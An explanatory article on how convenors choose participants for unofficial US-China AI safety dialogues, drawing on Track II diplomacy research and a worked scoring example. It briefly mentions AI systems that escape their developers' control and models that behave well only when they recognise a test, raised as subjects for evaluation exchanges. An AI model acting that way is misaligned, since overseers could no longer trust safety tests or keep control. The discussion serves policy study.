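# Choosing participants for unofficial AI safety dialogues between rival states

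## Unofficial AI dialogues and the people who attend them

Unofficial AI safety dialogues are private meetings in which scientists, former officials, policy specialists and company staff from rival states discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. Think tanks and universities usually run them, and most current ones are between Americans and Chinese. Topics include AI-assisted hacking, making biological weapons with AI, AI in military command, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Unofficial dialogues between rival states existed long before AI safety became a topic. Soviet and Western scientists met at the Pugwash Conferences during the Cold War, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit that now runs several such dialogues, has worked on exchanges with China since 1972, according to KPBS's *When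 Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a September 2026 report.

### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks between states by how closely the participants answer to their governments. Track 1 talks are official, and participants speak under instruction. On 20 September 2026, for example, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led delegations in New York that discussed trade and then AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

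Track 1.5 dialogues are unofficial talks that serving officials attend in a personal capacity alongside people from outside government. One such meeting, in Beijing in late August 2026, dealt partly with AI guardrails. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, wrote on social media that he had taken part, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*.

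Track II dialogues are unofficial talks among non-officials, who may be close to their governments but do not represent them. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, allows participants to keep close professional contacts in government, provided everyone understands that they speak for themselves. An established example on AI is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

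The labels apply to meetings, and people move between the different kinds. Sarah Beran was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council in 2022. In September 2026 she was about to become president of the National Committee, which hosts Track II meetings.

### Sending a delegation and choosing one

Governments choose their official delegations mostly by rank and portfolio. When Reuters described the preparations for the September talks, the main doubt on the Chinese side was whether the leader would be He, Bessent's counterpart in protocol, or Ding Xuexiang, the Politburo Standing Committee member who coordinates technology policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, were possible additions. Because all of these people hold an office, the other side knows whose views they are stating and where their reports will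 go.

The convenor of an unofficial dialogue, the organisation that sets it up, starts with an empty list and has to judge each candidate's standing, access and candour. Standing is the reputation that makes others take a participant's word seriously. Access is the ability to get a message to decision-makers. Candour is the freedom and willingness to say things that depart from the official position.

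The choice of participants matters a good deal because a Track II meeting cannot bind anyone, so its ideas reach governments only through the people who attended. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such a dialogue can never claim more access than a Track I meeting. He says it is useful for working out ideas that serving officials have no time for, while leaving governments "total deniability" about the result. Governments can then adopt some of the ideas or ignore them. A dialogue therefore needs people who will think beyond their government's position, and it needs people whom officials will consult afterwards.

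Beran gives the clearest account of an idea passing from unofficial dialogue into official talks. Direct talks between the American and Chinese armed forces stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran told NPR that the American side then used Track II dialogues to suggest how those talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. Officials took the results into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their 2023 summit in California to restart the military dialogue. Beran's account is specific and first-hand, since she was in government receiving the results of the dialogues. The process would have worked only if some of the American participants had the White House's trust and some of the Chinese participants could report to people with influence.

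In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, says that only years of quiet Track II discussion made that possible. He may be right, but he is crediting a process in which he took part, and nobody can observe what the two leaders would have said without it.

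Choosing participants badly can also do damage. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as improperly dealing with an adversary, which can hurt their careers or their credibility at home, and that officials may take the meeting for an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy. Technical participants might pass on insights that help a rival build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues recommend looking for people who will engage constructively and are likely to respect a rule against sharing technical specifics. The advice in their guide is informed judgement based on comparable past events, the literature on Track II diplomacy and their own experience, not a measured result.

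### The main series

Several ongoing dialogues between Americans and Chinese now touch on AI safety. Brookings and Tsinghua had been meeting for seven years by July 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists. The National Committee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, both run dialogues that now include AI among other topics. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs a Track II channel specifically on AI.

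| Series | Start | Convenors | Kinds of participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security | About 2019 | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former officials and experts without a government post |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | 2023 | Safe AI Forum | Senior scientists from China and other countries |
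| National Committee dialogues, including one on the digital economy | Running by 2026 | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | Experts from both countries |
| CSIS dialogue on economics, including AI | Running by 2026 | Center for Strategic and International Studies | Policy specialists, including China scholars |
| US–China Track II AI dialogue | Running by 2026 | Craig Mundie is one of the co-chairs | Includes a former technology executive |

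A dialogue's subject partly determines who attends. A dialogue on national security needs people who know how a defence ministry or a security council works, while a scientific one can do without them. An economic dialogue that adds AI to its agenda already has members chosen for other purposes. Scott Kennedy, the China specialist who takes part in the CSIS dialogue, values it as a "road map" of each side's views and likely reactions. That fairly describes what policy specialists can offer, which is different from a shared technical judgement on whether a safety test works.

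Many other dialogues take place outside these named series. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 alone. She values their candour, saying that people can raise sensitive matters because nobody expects them to reach a public consensus.

### Official talks in 2026

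For most of the time since these series began, the two governments had little official conversation about AI for the series to inform. After a single intergovernmental meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and Trump's return to office, the US government stayed lukewarm about a safety dialogue and concentrated on chip export controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 19 May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed at that month's Beijing summit to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, though Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less enthusiastic, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to agree on them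 with a competitor.

Reuters' sources had expected the first session to take place in mid-September and cover only AI, while a Treasury spokesperson denied that the department had planned any meeting. Instead, the two countries discussed both AI and tariffs in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

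Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, and the American name is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chinese statements still use "artificial intelligence".

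The incident channel still lacked working details in mid-November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was unclear whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. On the wider agenda, Bessent said in a 10 November speech to the National Committee that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

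Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should launch a major military action on its own. The understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Until a text or a matching Chinese account exists, the agreement rests on one official's report of a conversation and is weaker than the nuclear affirmation of 2024.

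The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade mechanism, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What official talks change for unofficial ones

The first effect is that participants need to reach different officials. Under Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side of official AI talks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Treasury Secretary Bessent as the lead US official on relations with China in 2026, and AI is now part of a trade process. A former diplomat with excellent contacts at the State Department may therefore be less useful for passing on messages than two years earlier, and someone who knows the Treasury may be more useful. The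 shift is only partial, since the Treasury and the National Security Council together wrote the November rule that tightened China's access to AI chips. Still, a convenor who drew up a guest list in 2024 has reason to review it.

Official talks also change what Chinese participants can safely do. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in October that an official dialogue matters because it is a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, which they note may limit what those participants can say. If both are right, approval from above should make it easier for a Chinese institute to send people to an unofficial meeting on the same subject. It is less clear whether those people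 would then speak more freely, because a government with a negotiating position has more reason to care what its experts say abroad.

The agenda also affects who should attend. Government teams that meet for a few hours cannot settle what counts as a serious AI incident, but unofficial groups can spend days on it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a system and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither would require the two countries to accept binding limits. These exchanges need people who run such tests, and a group made up only of former diplomats would struggle with them.

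Chinese commentators are also drawing on unofficial participants. In October an account called Yuyuan Tantian, which has links to Chinese state television, discussed the November round with core participants in the US–China Track II dialogue, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, among others. Its article, republished by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed a common classification of AI risks and rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly. It also cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, and readers cannot tell from the article which of these ideas came from the Track II participants.

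Some participants become part of the official process. According to one of Reuters' sources, Mundie sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the September talks. This role gives a co-chair a high level of access, but once people on the other side know that he brings messages from Washington, they may take his private opinions as official messages too.

Officials may still not listen. Some Track II participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages less with their dialogues than earlier administrations did, which makes the work harder. Kennedy said that the dialogues need some government support on both sides and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. They were speaking in the days before the New York talks, when the official channel barely existed. Bessent chose to give his November speech to the National Committee, which suggests some regard for at least one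 convenor, though giving a speech is a much smaller commitment than sending officials to the committee's meetings or reading its reports. Beran planned to base the committee's next AI discussion on whatever the two presidents said together in Washington. A dialogue based on a summit statement would benefit from participants who can explain what each government meant by it.

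## The trade-off between standing, access and candour

The military talks that Sarah Beran described were first suggested in an unofficial meeting and later agreed by two presidents. Most suggestions get nowhere near that far. Specialists call the movement of ideas or information from an unofficial dialogue into official policy "transfer", and they disagree about which participants make it likely.

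### How a remark reaches policy

Suppose a Chinese engineer at a dialogue knows that her institute cannot tell when a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. For this to affect American policy, she has to say so, an American participant has to pass it on to an official in Washington, and the official has to believe it.

A participant may say nothing about weaknesses in her employer's safety tests if the employer has assured the authorities that they are sound, or if a colleague is taking notes for someone senior. In *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*, Carson (2012) interviewed an organiser of Israeli–Palestinian meetings who thought that participants postured for their own side as well as for the other. Candour therefore depends partly on who else is in the delegation.

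Even if a participant speaks candidly, the American who hears her may not know anyone worth telling. Guest and colleagues expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, so its reach depends largely on whom the participants know. The message may also be hard to pass on. One group that Carson studied produced a planning document so complicated that its members decided they could not simply give it to governments. They sent a senior Israeli, a senior Palestinian, a German general and the meeting's facilitator to explain it in person to officials in the United States and Europe.

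The official may then hear the message but discount it. Guest and colleagues recommend the usual "Chatham House" norm, under which participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. The norm makes it easier to speak freely, but it also means that the official cannot judge the engineer's reputation and has to rely on the messenger's. A messenger therefore needs standing as well as contacts.

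The dialogue's own standing matters too. According to Guest and colleagues, the Pugwash Conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. President Johnson's administration avoided engaging with Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. Even a scientist with an excellent personal reputation could lose influence by attending such a meeting.

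Finally, the official must have a use for the idea. The Jerusalem Old City Initiative, one of Carson's cases, briefed American officials every year during the Bush administration and met mostly with disbelief that it had taken on such a controversial subject. Interest became intense only when Washington tried to revive the peace process with the Annapolis Conference of 2007, and choosing different participants could not have produced that interest.

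### Burton's case for "influentials"

CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*, a blog post from a policy centre at the University of Ottawa, traces modern unofficial diplomacy to John Burton's work in the 1960s. Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat who became an academic in London, thought it useless to invite officials because they would defend fixed positions and treat every gain for the other side as a loss for their own. He looked instead for "influentials", people close to power who do not make the decisions. They would know official policy without being bound by it, and they would have the connections to take new ideas back to decision-makers.

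Burton's method also depended on a trained facilitator, who led the participants away from bargaining and towards a joint analysis of the dispute, and left the proposals to them. Burton first used the method on a conflict between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. CIPS credits his workshops with helping to resolve the conflict, but Fraser (2012) notes in a master's project, *Track Two Diplomacy*, that scholars have debated how decisive they were.

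Burton also seems to have been too optimistic about what influentials would do afterwards. According to Carson, Burton expected new ideas simply to move into official negotiations, partly because the participants were so close to decision-makers and partly because the solutions would be obvious to everyone. Practitioners accepted only about a decade later that transfer was difficult and that organisers had to plan for it. Burton's argument is a good guide to the kind of person who could carry an idea home, but that person may still not do so.

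Participants can also lose their influence over time. The Dartmouth Conferences, unofficial US–Soviet meetings that began in 1960, chose people for their knowledge and their political credibility with the administration in office, according to Fraser. Organisers have to reassess that credibility after each change of government.

One drawback of Burton's approach is whom it excludes. CIPS points out that the early dialogues brought together elites and left out people seldom found among them, notably women. A convenor who looks only for people close to power will tend to find people with similar careers and views. This matters for AI safety because some of the people who understand the risks best have never worked near a government.

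### The return-home problem

Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, ran Israeli–Palestinian workshops from the 1980s and paid more attention to what happened after the meeting. In Carson's account, he divided transfer into the change in a participant's perceptions and attitudes, and the effect of that change on policymaking. The gap between them became known as the "re-entry" problem. Participants whose views have shifted return to colleagues who did not share the experience and may not welcome its results.

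A participant who argues strongly at home for a view formed in the dialogue may seem to have fallen under the other side's influence, and so lose the standing that made them worth inviting. Keeping quiet protects that standing, but the participant then passes on nothing they learned. A dialogue that changes minds effectively can therefore make its participants less persuasive at home. A known sceptic's favourable report may carry unusual weight because sceptics are less likely to be suspected of such influence.

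Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for the American research organisation RAND, divides the work of unofficial security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia into three stages. In "socialisation", a small group of influential people learns new ways of thinking about security. In "filtering", the ideas spread through the media, parliaments, schools and citizens' groups. In "policy adjustment", governments change what they do. The stages need not come in that order, and filtering was often the weakest. In the Middle East, domestic hostility made participants cautious about sharing their ideas with a wider public. Arabs could endanger themselves by favouring cooperation with Israel, while Israelis suspected that appearing cooperative would signal weakness.

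Kelman's practice suggests two partial remedies. He replaced one-off workshops with a series in which the same people met repeatedly, and the project used many channels, including personal contacts, briefings, articles and speeches. A participant with several audiences at home does not depend on persuading one suspicious superior.

Ideas also spread more easily when the people promoting them can present them as home-grown. RAND describes Indian policymakers who attended unofficial workshops and turned a proposal from outside the region into their own call for an organisation to monitor agreements between India and Pakistan. According to the organiser whom Carson interviewed, American officials liked the Jerusalem project's ideas but did not want them to look American, so they encouraged the group to publish them. Convenors therefore have a reason to prefer participants who will rework a proposal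 in their own terms over those who will only pass on a joint statement.

Guest and colleagues warn that trust between participants suffers when one of them expresses a view and that person's organisation later acts against it. Organisers should therefore make sure everyone understands how little influence some participants have over their own institutions, especially when a well-known name leads the other side to overestimate that influence.

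### Kraft's autonomy dilemma

Kelman and Christopher Mitchell, another scholar of conflict resolution, both argued that the closer participants are to decision-makers, the more likely they are to conform politically and resist change. Participants further from official circles are more flexible. The political scientist Herman Kraft gave this difficulty its usual name, the autonomy dilemma, in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000), which focuses on ASEAN-ISIS, a network of policy institutes from the region's countries.

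According to Carson, an unofficial dialogue needs some closeness to governments for its ideas to reach them, but a government that is close to the participants or sponsors the talks can restrict what the participants discuss and what positions they take. The dialogue then runs into the same obstacles as the official talks it was supposed to help. Fraser describes the extreme case, in which the official process co-opts the unofficial dialogue and the dialogue loses the independence that made it useful.

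Convenors face this problem when they raise money as well as when they choose participants. RAND reports that some of the most prominent Middle Eastern dialogue groups could not have survived without money from the US government or other outside, largely Western, sources. Private money does not always solve the problem, as Pugwash found when Eaton funded it.

Closeness to government can also do harm years later. Job (2003), in *Track 2 Diplomacy*, describes the Institute of Pacific Relations, which business, social and education leaders from both sides of the Pacific founded in 1925. It had privileged access to senior decision-makers, although serving officials took no active part in it. During the McCarthy era's anti-communist campaigns its connections became a liability, and the institute closed in 1960. This is a single, rather dramatic case, but an American advising Chinese institutes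 on AI safety in 2026, or a Chinese scientist with many American friends, could reasonably worry about something similar.

Job observes that organisers of Asia-Pacific dialogues choose people as national representatives, but that those people do not necessarily argue for national policy. A convenor may be able to find well-connected people who still speak freely, although it is hard to tell who will do so before the first meeting.

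Organisers can also change the conditions in which people speak. When violence and travel restrictions kept the Jerusalem group from meeting, its organisers commissioned Israelis and Palestinians to write papers instead. An organiser told Carson that writing helped people to focus and removed the need to posture. Participants who had been suspicious or indifferent began to see the logic of the ideas once they had to write about them. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping some or all names from the public. This lowers the political risk of attending, but it denies participants credit for attending and may make the dialogue look less credible. They suggest publishing only the names of people who gain from the publicity.

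### What studies of transfer find about connections

These arguments are plausible, but few studies support them, and those mostly rely on the people who ran the meetings. Carson notes that secrecy limits the literature, most of which comes from "scholar-practitioners", academics who also organise dialogues.

Kaye's RAND study is the broadest of the studies and the closest in subject to AI safety, because its dialogues dealt with arms control and other cooperative security measures. She compared two regions over roughly fifteen years. In the Middle East alone, about 750 people took part in such activities during the 1990s, an estimated 200 of them from the military. Overall, she found that these dialogues shaped the views and knowledge of civilian and military elites but rarely led to dramatic policy changes.

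Her evidence on participants' connections supports both sides of Kraft's dilemma. Organisers could find people open to new ideas, but those people often had limited influence with policymakers. Some participants remained attached to national positions, and a few left with a worse opinion of their adversary than before. In South Asia, officials were often suspicious of the dialogues, and ideas could reach them only through informal, ad hoc channels.

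Kaye's best examples of transfer also come from South Asia. India and Pakistan adopted several measures that unofficial forums had discussed first, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests. A Pakistani general who had taken part in several dialogues, and had published a book favourable to cooperative security, later became ambassador to the United States. His case suggests that a convenor should consider what posts people may hold in ten years as well as whom they know now. Kaye advises inviting a wide range of people for this reason.

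These successes do not prove that the South Asian groups chose better participants. The public there was more receptive to reconciliation, and the governments already had diplomatic relations, which many Arab states did not have with Israel. Kaye compared regions and their dialogues, not types of participant.

Carson's paper is much smaller but deals more directly with the choice of participants. In June 2012 she interviewed one practitioner from each of two Israeli–Palestinian projects, asking both the same questions. Three former Canadian diplomats led the first project, which worked on how to govern and police Jerusalem's walled Old City after a peace agreement. The second, sponsored by a German foundation, examined the role of an international security force after such an agreement and held four meetings, in Cyprus and Jerusalem.

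In the Jerusalem project, the two delegations differed as the autonomy dilemma predicts. The Israelis included former senior officials, negotiators, lawyers, retired officers and academics. They could speak and argue freely, but the organiser never knew how far up the government their reports went. The Palestinians needed their authority's approval and were more likely to keep to official positions. The organiser described some of them as "official in drag". The Palestinians' ideas were less adventurous, but whatever the group discussed reached senior levels of the authority.

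The project on the security force included people who still held office, and its facilitator noticed that they observed more than they took part. The facilitator nevertheless thought that participants' past or present positions were essential to getting the material into policy circles. About eight participants stayed throughout the project and had useful contacts in government and the military. The facilitator's two observations are compatible if discussing the material and reporting it are partly separate roles, since an official who says little can still listen well.

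Carson concludes that documents from both projects reached people in powerful positions, but it is less clear whether they changed anything. Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, appeared to use the Jerusalem group's material in his negotiations, but she could not establish that it came from the project. Official talks were inactive for most of the period, so there were often no negotiations for the ideas to influence. She also did not interview the participants or the officials who received the documents, and organisers are inclined to think that their work reached the right people.

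Two other findings that Carson reports complicate the case for well-connected participants. Esra Çuhadar and Bruce Dayton, who studied Israeli–Palestinian initiatives after the Oslo Accords of 1993, found that organisers strongly preferred to invite the "right" participants, often a mixture of politically influential people and experts. But inviting influential people was not enough. The organisers and participants also had to do more to pass on the results, and the official negotiators and their leaders had to be open to outside ideas.

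The Oslo talks look like the strongest evidence for connections. Three Palestinians and four Israelis, all closely tied to their leaders, began informally and reached an agreement that the official talks in Washington had not. Hussein Agha and his co-authors count the participants' backgrounds and connections among the important reasons. But the Palestinian leadership had also lost Arab support by backing Iraq in the Gulf War and had strong reasons to seek a settlement. Well-connected people with less motivated leaders might have achieved very little. Together, these studies support the view that some connection to government is close to necessary for transfer, but they give no good estimate of how much is best.

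### The published selection criteria

Guest and colleagues list seven qualities for AI convenors to look for in each participant. They adapted the list from two guides to Track II work, by Burgess and Burgess (2010) and Peter Jones (2015). Both are mainly handbooks by experienced practitioners who had violent conflict in mind, particularly conflict between groups within a country. Guest and colleagues only "suspect" that many of the qualities also apply to AI safety dialogues.

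| Participants should… | What it helps with | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Be well connected to the groups that the dialogue hopes to influence | Taking ideas home | Case studies by RAND and Carson, neither able to prove cause |
| Be ready to look beyond official positions and develop new ideas | Saying something new | Carson's contrast between Israelis and Palestinians; RAND's reports of participants who would not move |
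| Have a reputation as thoughtful, honest and trustworthy | Being believed | Practitioners' experience |
| See the problem realistically, including how hard it may be to solve | Useful discussion | Practitioners' experience |
| Want to solve the issues under discussion | Useful discussion | Practitioners' experience; RAND's advice to include some initially hostile people partly conflicts with it |
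| Tend to follow the dialogue's rules and norms | Trust in the room | Practitioners' experience |
| Have good interpersonal skills | Trust in the room | Practitioners' experience |

The evidence from studies is weak for the first two and weaker for the other five. Jones also supervised Carson's paper, so its results are not entirely independent of the handbook tradition. The other five are still sensible. Avoiding people who leak confidential remarks makes sense without a controlled trial, and people who have run many meetings have probably learned something about which participants disrupt them. The rules for AI dialogues should include the one against sharing technical specifics.

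The list's main weakness is that it does not weight the qualities. Kraft's dilemma is a trade-off between the first two, and a convenor filling twelve places will meet many candidates who are strong on one and weak on the other. CIPS complains that many practitioners "trust their gut" when deciding whom to involve, without setting out how they expect the dialogue to have an effect. A convenor who does set this out will see that no one participant needs all the qualities.

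### Scoring a guest list

As an illustration with invented numbers, each person can be scored from 0 to 1 on access, standing and candour. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough chance that one of that person's own new ideas will reach a decision-maker who takes it seriously. Multiplying is appropriate because all three qualities are needed, so a person with no access scores zero, however brilliant or frank.

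| Participant | Access | Standing | Candour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving adviser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Retired official | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Independent scholar | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

A convenor who ranked candidates this way would invite retired officials first and leave out the scholar. Burton recommends more or less the same, since retired officials are typical influentials, with moderate scores on everything.

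Suppose the adviser and the scholar attend together, and the adviser passes on the scholar's idea half the time. The scholar is candid enough to raise the idea, and the adviser has the access and standing to take it to the decision-maker. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.32. That is about seven times the scholar's score alone and more than twice the adviser's. It is also higher than the retired official's score, even though the scholar and the adviser each scored lower than the official individually.

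But the adviser's presence may make the scholar more careful. If the scholar's candour falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the result becomes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.14, which is no better than the adviser alone. With these numbers, the scholar's candour has to stay above about 0.58 for the pair to do better than one retired official.

The retired official could also relay the scholar's idea. If the scholar speaks freely in front of the official, who relays the idea half the time, the chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.16. This is half the chance with the adviser and a frank scholar, but slightly higher than with the adviser and a nervous one. The choice between the adviser and the retired official depends on how much the scholar would hold back in front of the adviser, which their individual scores don't measure. Convenors therefore have to judge a list as a set. The scholar has the lowest score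 in the table but supplies the idea in the best result, and the adviser is most useful as a listener.

How often the adviser relays ideas matters as much as the participants' personalities. If the adviser passed on the scholar's idea every time, even the nervous scholar's chance would rise to 0.29. Organisers may be able to raise the relay rate by preparing short notes, following up after the meeting or arranging briefings, the kind of additional work Çuhadar and Dayton thought necessary. This work is often easier than finding a more influential participant.

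Nobody can measure a person's candour to one decimal place, and small changes in the model's numbers change the ranking. The model treats the three qualities as separate, but access tends to reduce candour, and unusual candour can damage a person's standing at home. It scores one idea at one meeting, which leaves out the trust that builds up over several years and the possibility that a junior participant will later hold office. It also does not account for whether the idea is any good, and a mistaken claim about the other side's intentions can spread just as easily through the same people.

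Candour is also not always the right thing to reward. A clear statement of the official position, with some of the reasons for it, can help people who have misunderstood it, and an adviser with a candour score of 0.2 may be the best person to give one. The model also leaves out harm, such as a damaged career or the disclosure of a technical detail that should have stayed private.

The calculation's main limitation is that it covers only one government. A proposal for reporting AI incidents, for example, needs both governments to take it seriously. If each independently had a 0.32 chance of doing so, the figure for the best pair, the chance that both would do so would be about 0.10. The real figure could be higher if one government's adoption of an idea attracts the other's attention, or lower if it makes the other suspicious.

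## Serving officials, retired officials and independent experts

One person can be an adviser, a retired official and a scholar over a career, although these are separate people in the scoring example. Brad Roberts was working at American think tanks when he helped write a 2000 report for the Council on Foreign Relations that recommended deeper nuclear dialogue with China. From 2009 to 2013 he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear and missile defence policy. In 2015 he became director of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy.

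The US–China strategic nuclear dialogue, a Track 1.5 series that ran from 2004 to 2019, is a better guide to how serving officials, retired officials and independent experts behave together than any AI dialogue so far. People from all three groups took part, and several have published accounts of it. Roberts (2020) writes in *Taking Stock* that he attended most of the meetings.

### Serving officials and "personal capacity"

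A serving official knows what the government is working on now and which options superiors have already rejected, and can take ideas to those superiors directly. But the official is limited in what they can say, and speaking "in a personal capacity" only partly removes that limit.

The phrase means that the speaker's words do not commit the government and nobody should attribute them. At the nuclear dialogue, the organisers announced this at the start of every round, and American officials repeated it before presenting papers. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) add in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that everyone still had to stay within limits and that nobody on either side believed they had "carte blanche". An official at an unofficial meeting still has to obey secrecy rules and works for the same superiors afterwards.

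Within those limits, participants could admit things their governments could not. Chinese participants often asked the United States to accept "mutual vulnerability", the idea that each country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the other had struck first. American participants, some of them very senior, readily agreed that this was already a fact. They explained that no president could say so to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. The Chinese side did not get the public commitment it wanted, but it learned that the obstacle was largely political.

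After three to five years of meetings, Chinese participants also grew more willing to say that a subject was under review in Beijing. They sometimes said only that "research was being done" and sometimes described debates at the highest levels.

Officials who take part in a personal capacity remain tied to their government's tactics. The organisers consulted the State and Defense departments before each round about timing, substance and the messages that Washington wanted to convey. In 2010 the US government decided to reserve its detailed briefing on the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, for official talks, hoping to draw China into them. The Chinese declined the briefing.

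An official's access comes with the post and usually ends with it. A convenor who invites an official for that access may need to invite the successor a year or two later. Roberts sees some benefit in the turnover, since he credits the nuclear dialogue with helping newly appointed American officials learn the subject quickly.

### Retired officials

Retired officials know how their government reaches decisions, and they can usually speak more freely than when they were in office. Their influence depends on former colleagues who are still in government. A Track II meeting in Thailand in May 2024 is an example of this working well.

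The meeting in Thailand took place around the time of the official AI talks in Geneva. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and another former senior official, who spoke to the press anonymously. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, both had joined such dialogues after leaving government. Their group had worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. At the meeting, it hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI systems and investigating accidents involving them.

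Before the trip, the American team met officials from the Pentagon's policy and emerging technology offices, and it planned to discuss the results with them afterwards. The anonymous official said that former officials also debrief their old colleagues less formally, "over a beer". He hoped the same happened on the Chinese side, which suggests that he did not know whether it did.

The retired officials also brought practical knowledge. Chinese participants initially preferred to discuss broad principles, according to the anonymous official, so the group played out a scenario in which one country's weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot. An algorithm caused the accident, but neither side would believe that explanation from a rival. The official thought the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss testing and accident investigations in detail.

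In December 2024, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a paper on the same subject, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), after nearly two years of Track II discussion. Its subject and timing make it likely that this was the Thailand group's work. A jointly written paper is a more concrete result than most unofficial dialogues achieve, but it doesn't show that either military has changed how it tests its systems.

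Access like that of Shanahan's group fades as old colleagues retire or change posts and former officials' knowledge of current policy goes out of date. In the United States, a change of administration also replaces many senior officials at once. In January 2025, Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, introduced a public event that Brookings (2025) held on its dialogue with Tsinghua. Trump took office later that month, and most of the political appointees Kahl had worked with left government.

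Retired career officers such as Shanahan probably lose less access when the administration changes, because many of their contacts are officers and civil servants who stay on. Former political appointees may regain more, since a later president from their party can appoint them or bring their colleagues back. Roberts spent the George W. Bush years at research institutes and entered government under Obama. A convenor who keeps inviting people from the party out of power may therefore have useful contacts after the next election, but will have a weaker connection to the present government.

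Former officials also vary widely in what they want from dialogue. Jeannette Chu, an export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July 2026 that talking to Chinese officials about AI lets Americans understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was defending official talks to an American audience. Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue could reasonably become more guarded if an American participant had said the same.

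### Independent experts

Independent experts have time to study a subject properly, which Edelman said serving officials lack. Roberts found that the nuclear dialogue made its best progress when Americans wrote new analysis between meetings, and that it lost momentum partly because this work stopped.

When the nuclear dialogue turned to cyber and space weapons, the organisers struggled to recruit Americans who understood both the technology and relations with China. China had people with deep technical knowledge, but they seemed isolated in very narrow groups. AI safety convenors are likely to face the same problem, because few people who test advanced models have also studied Chinese policy.

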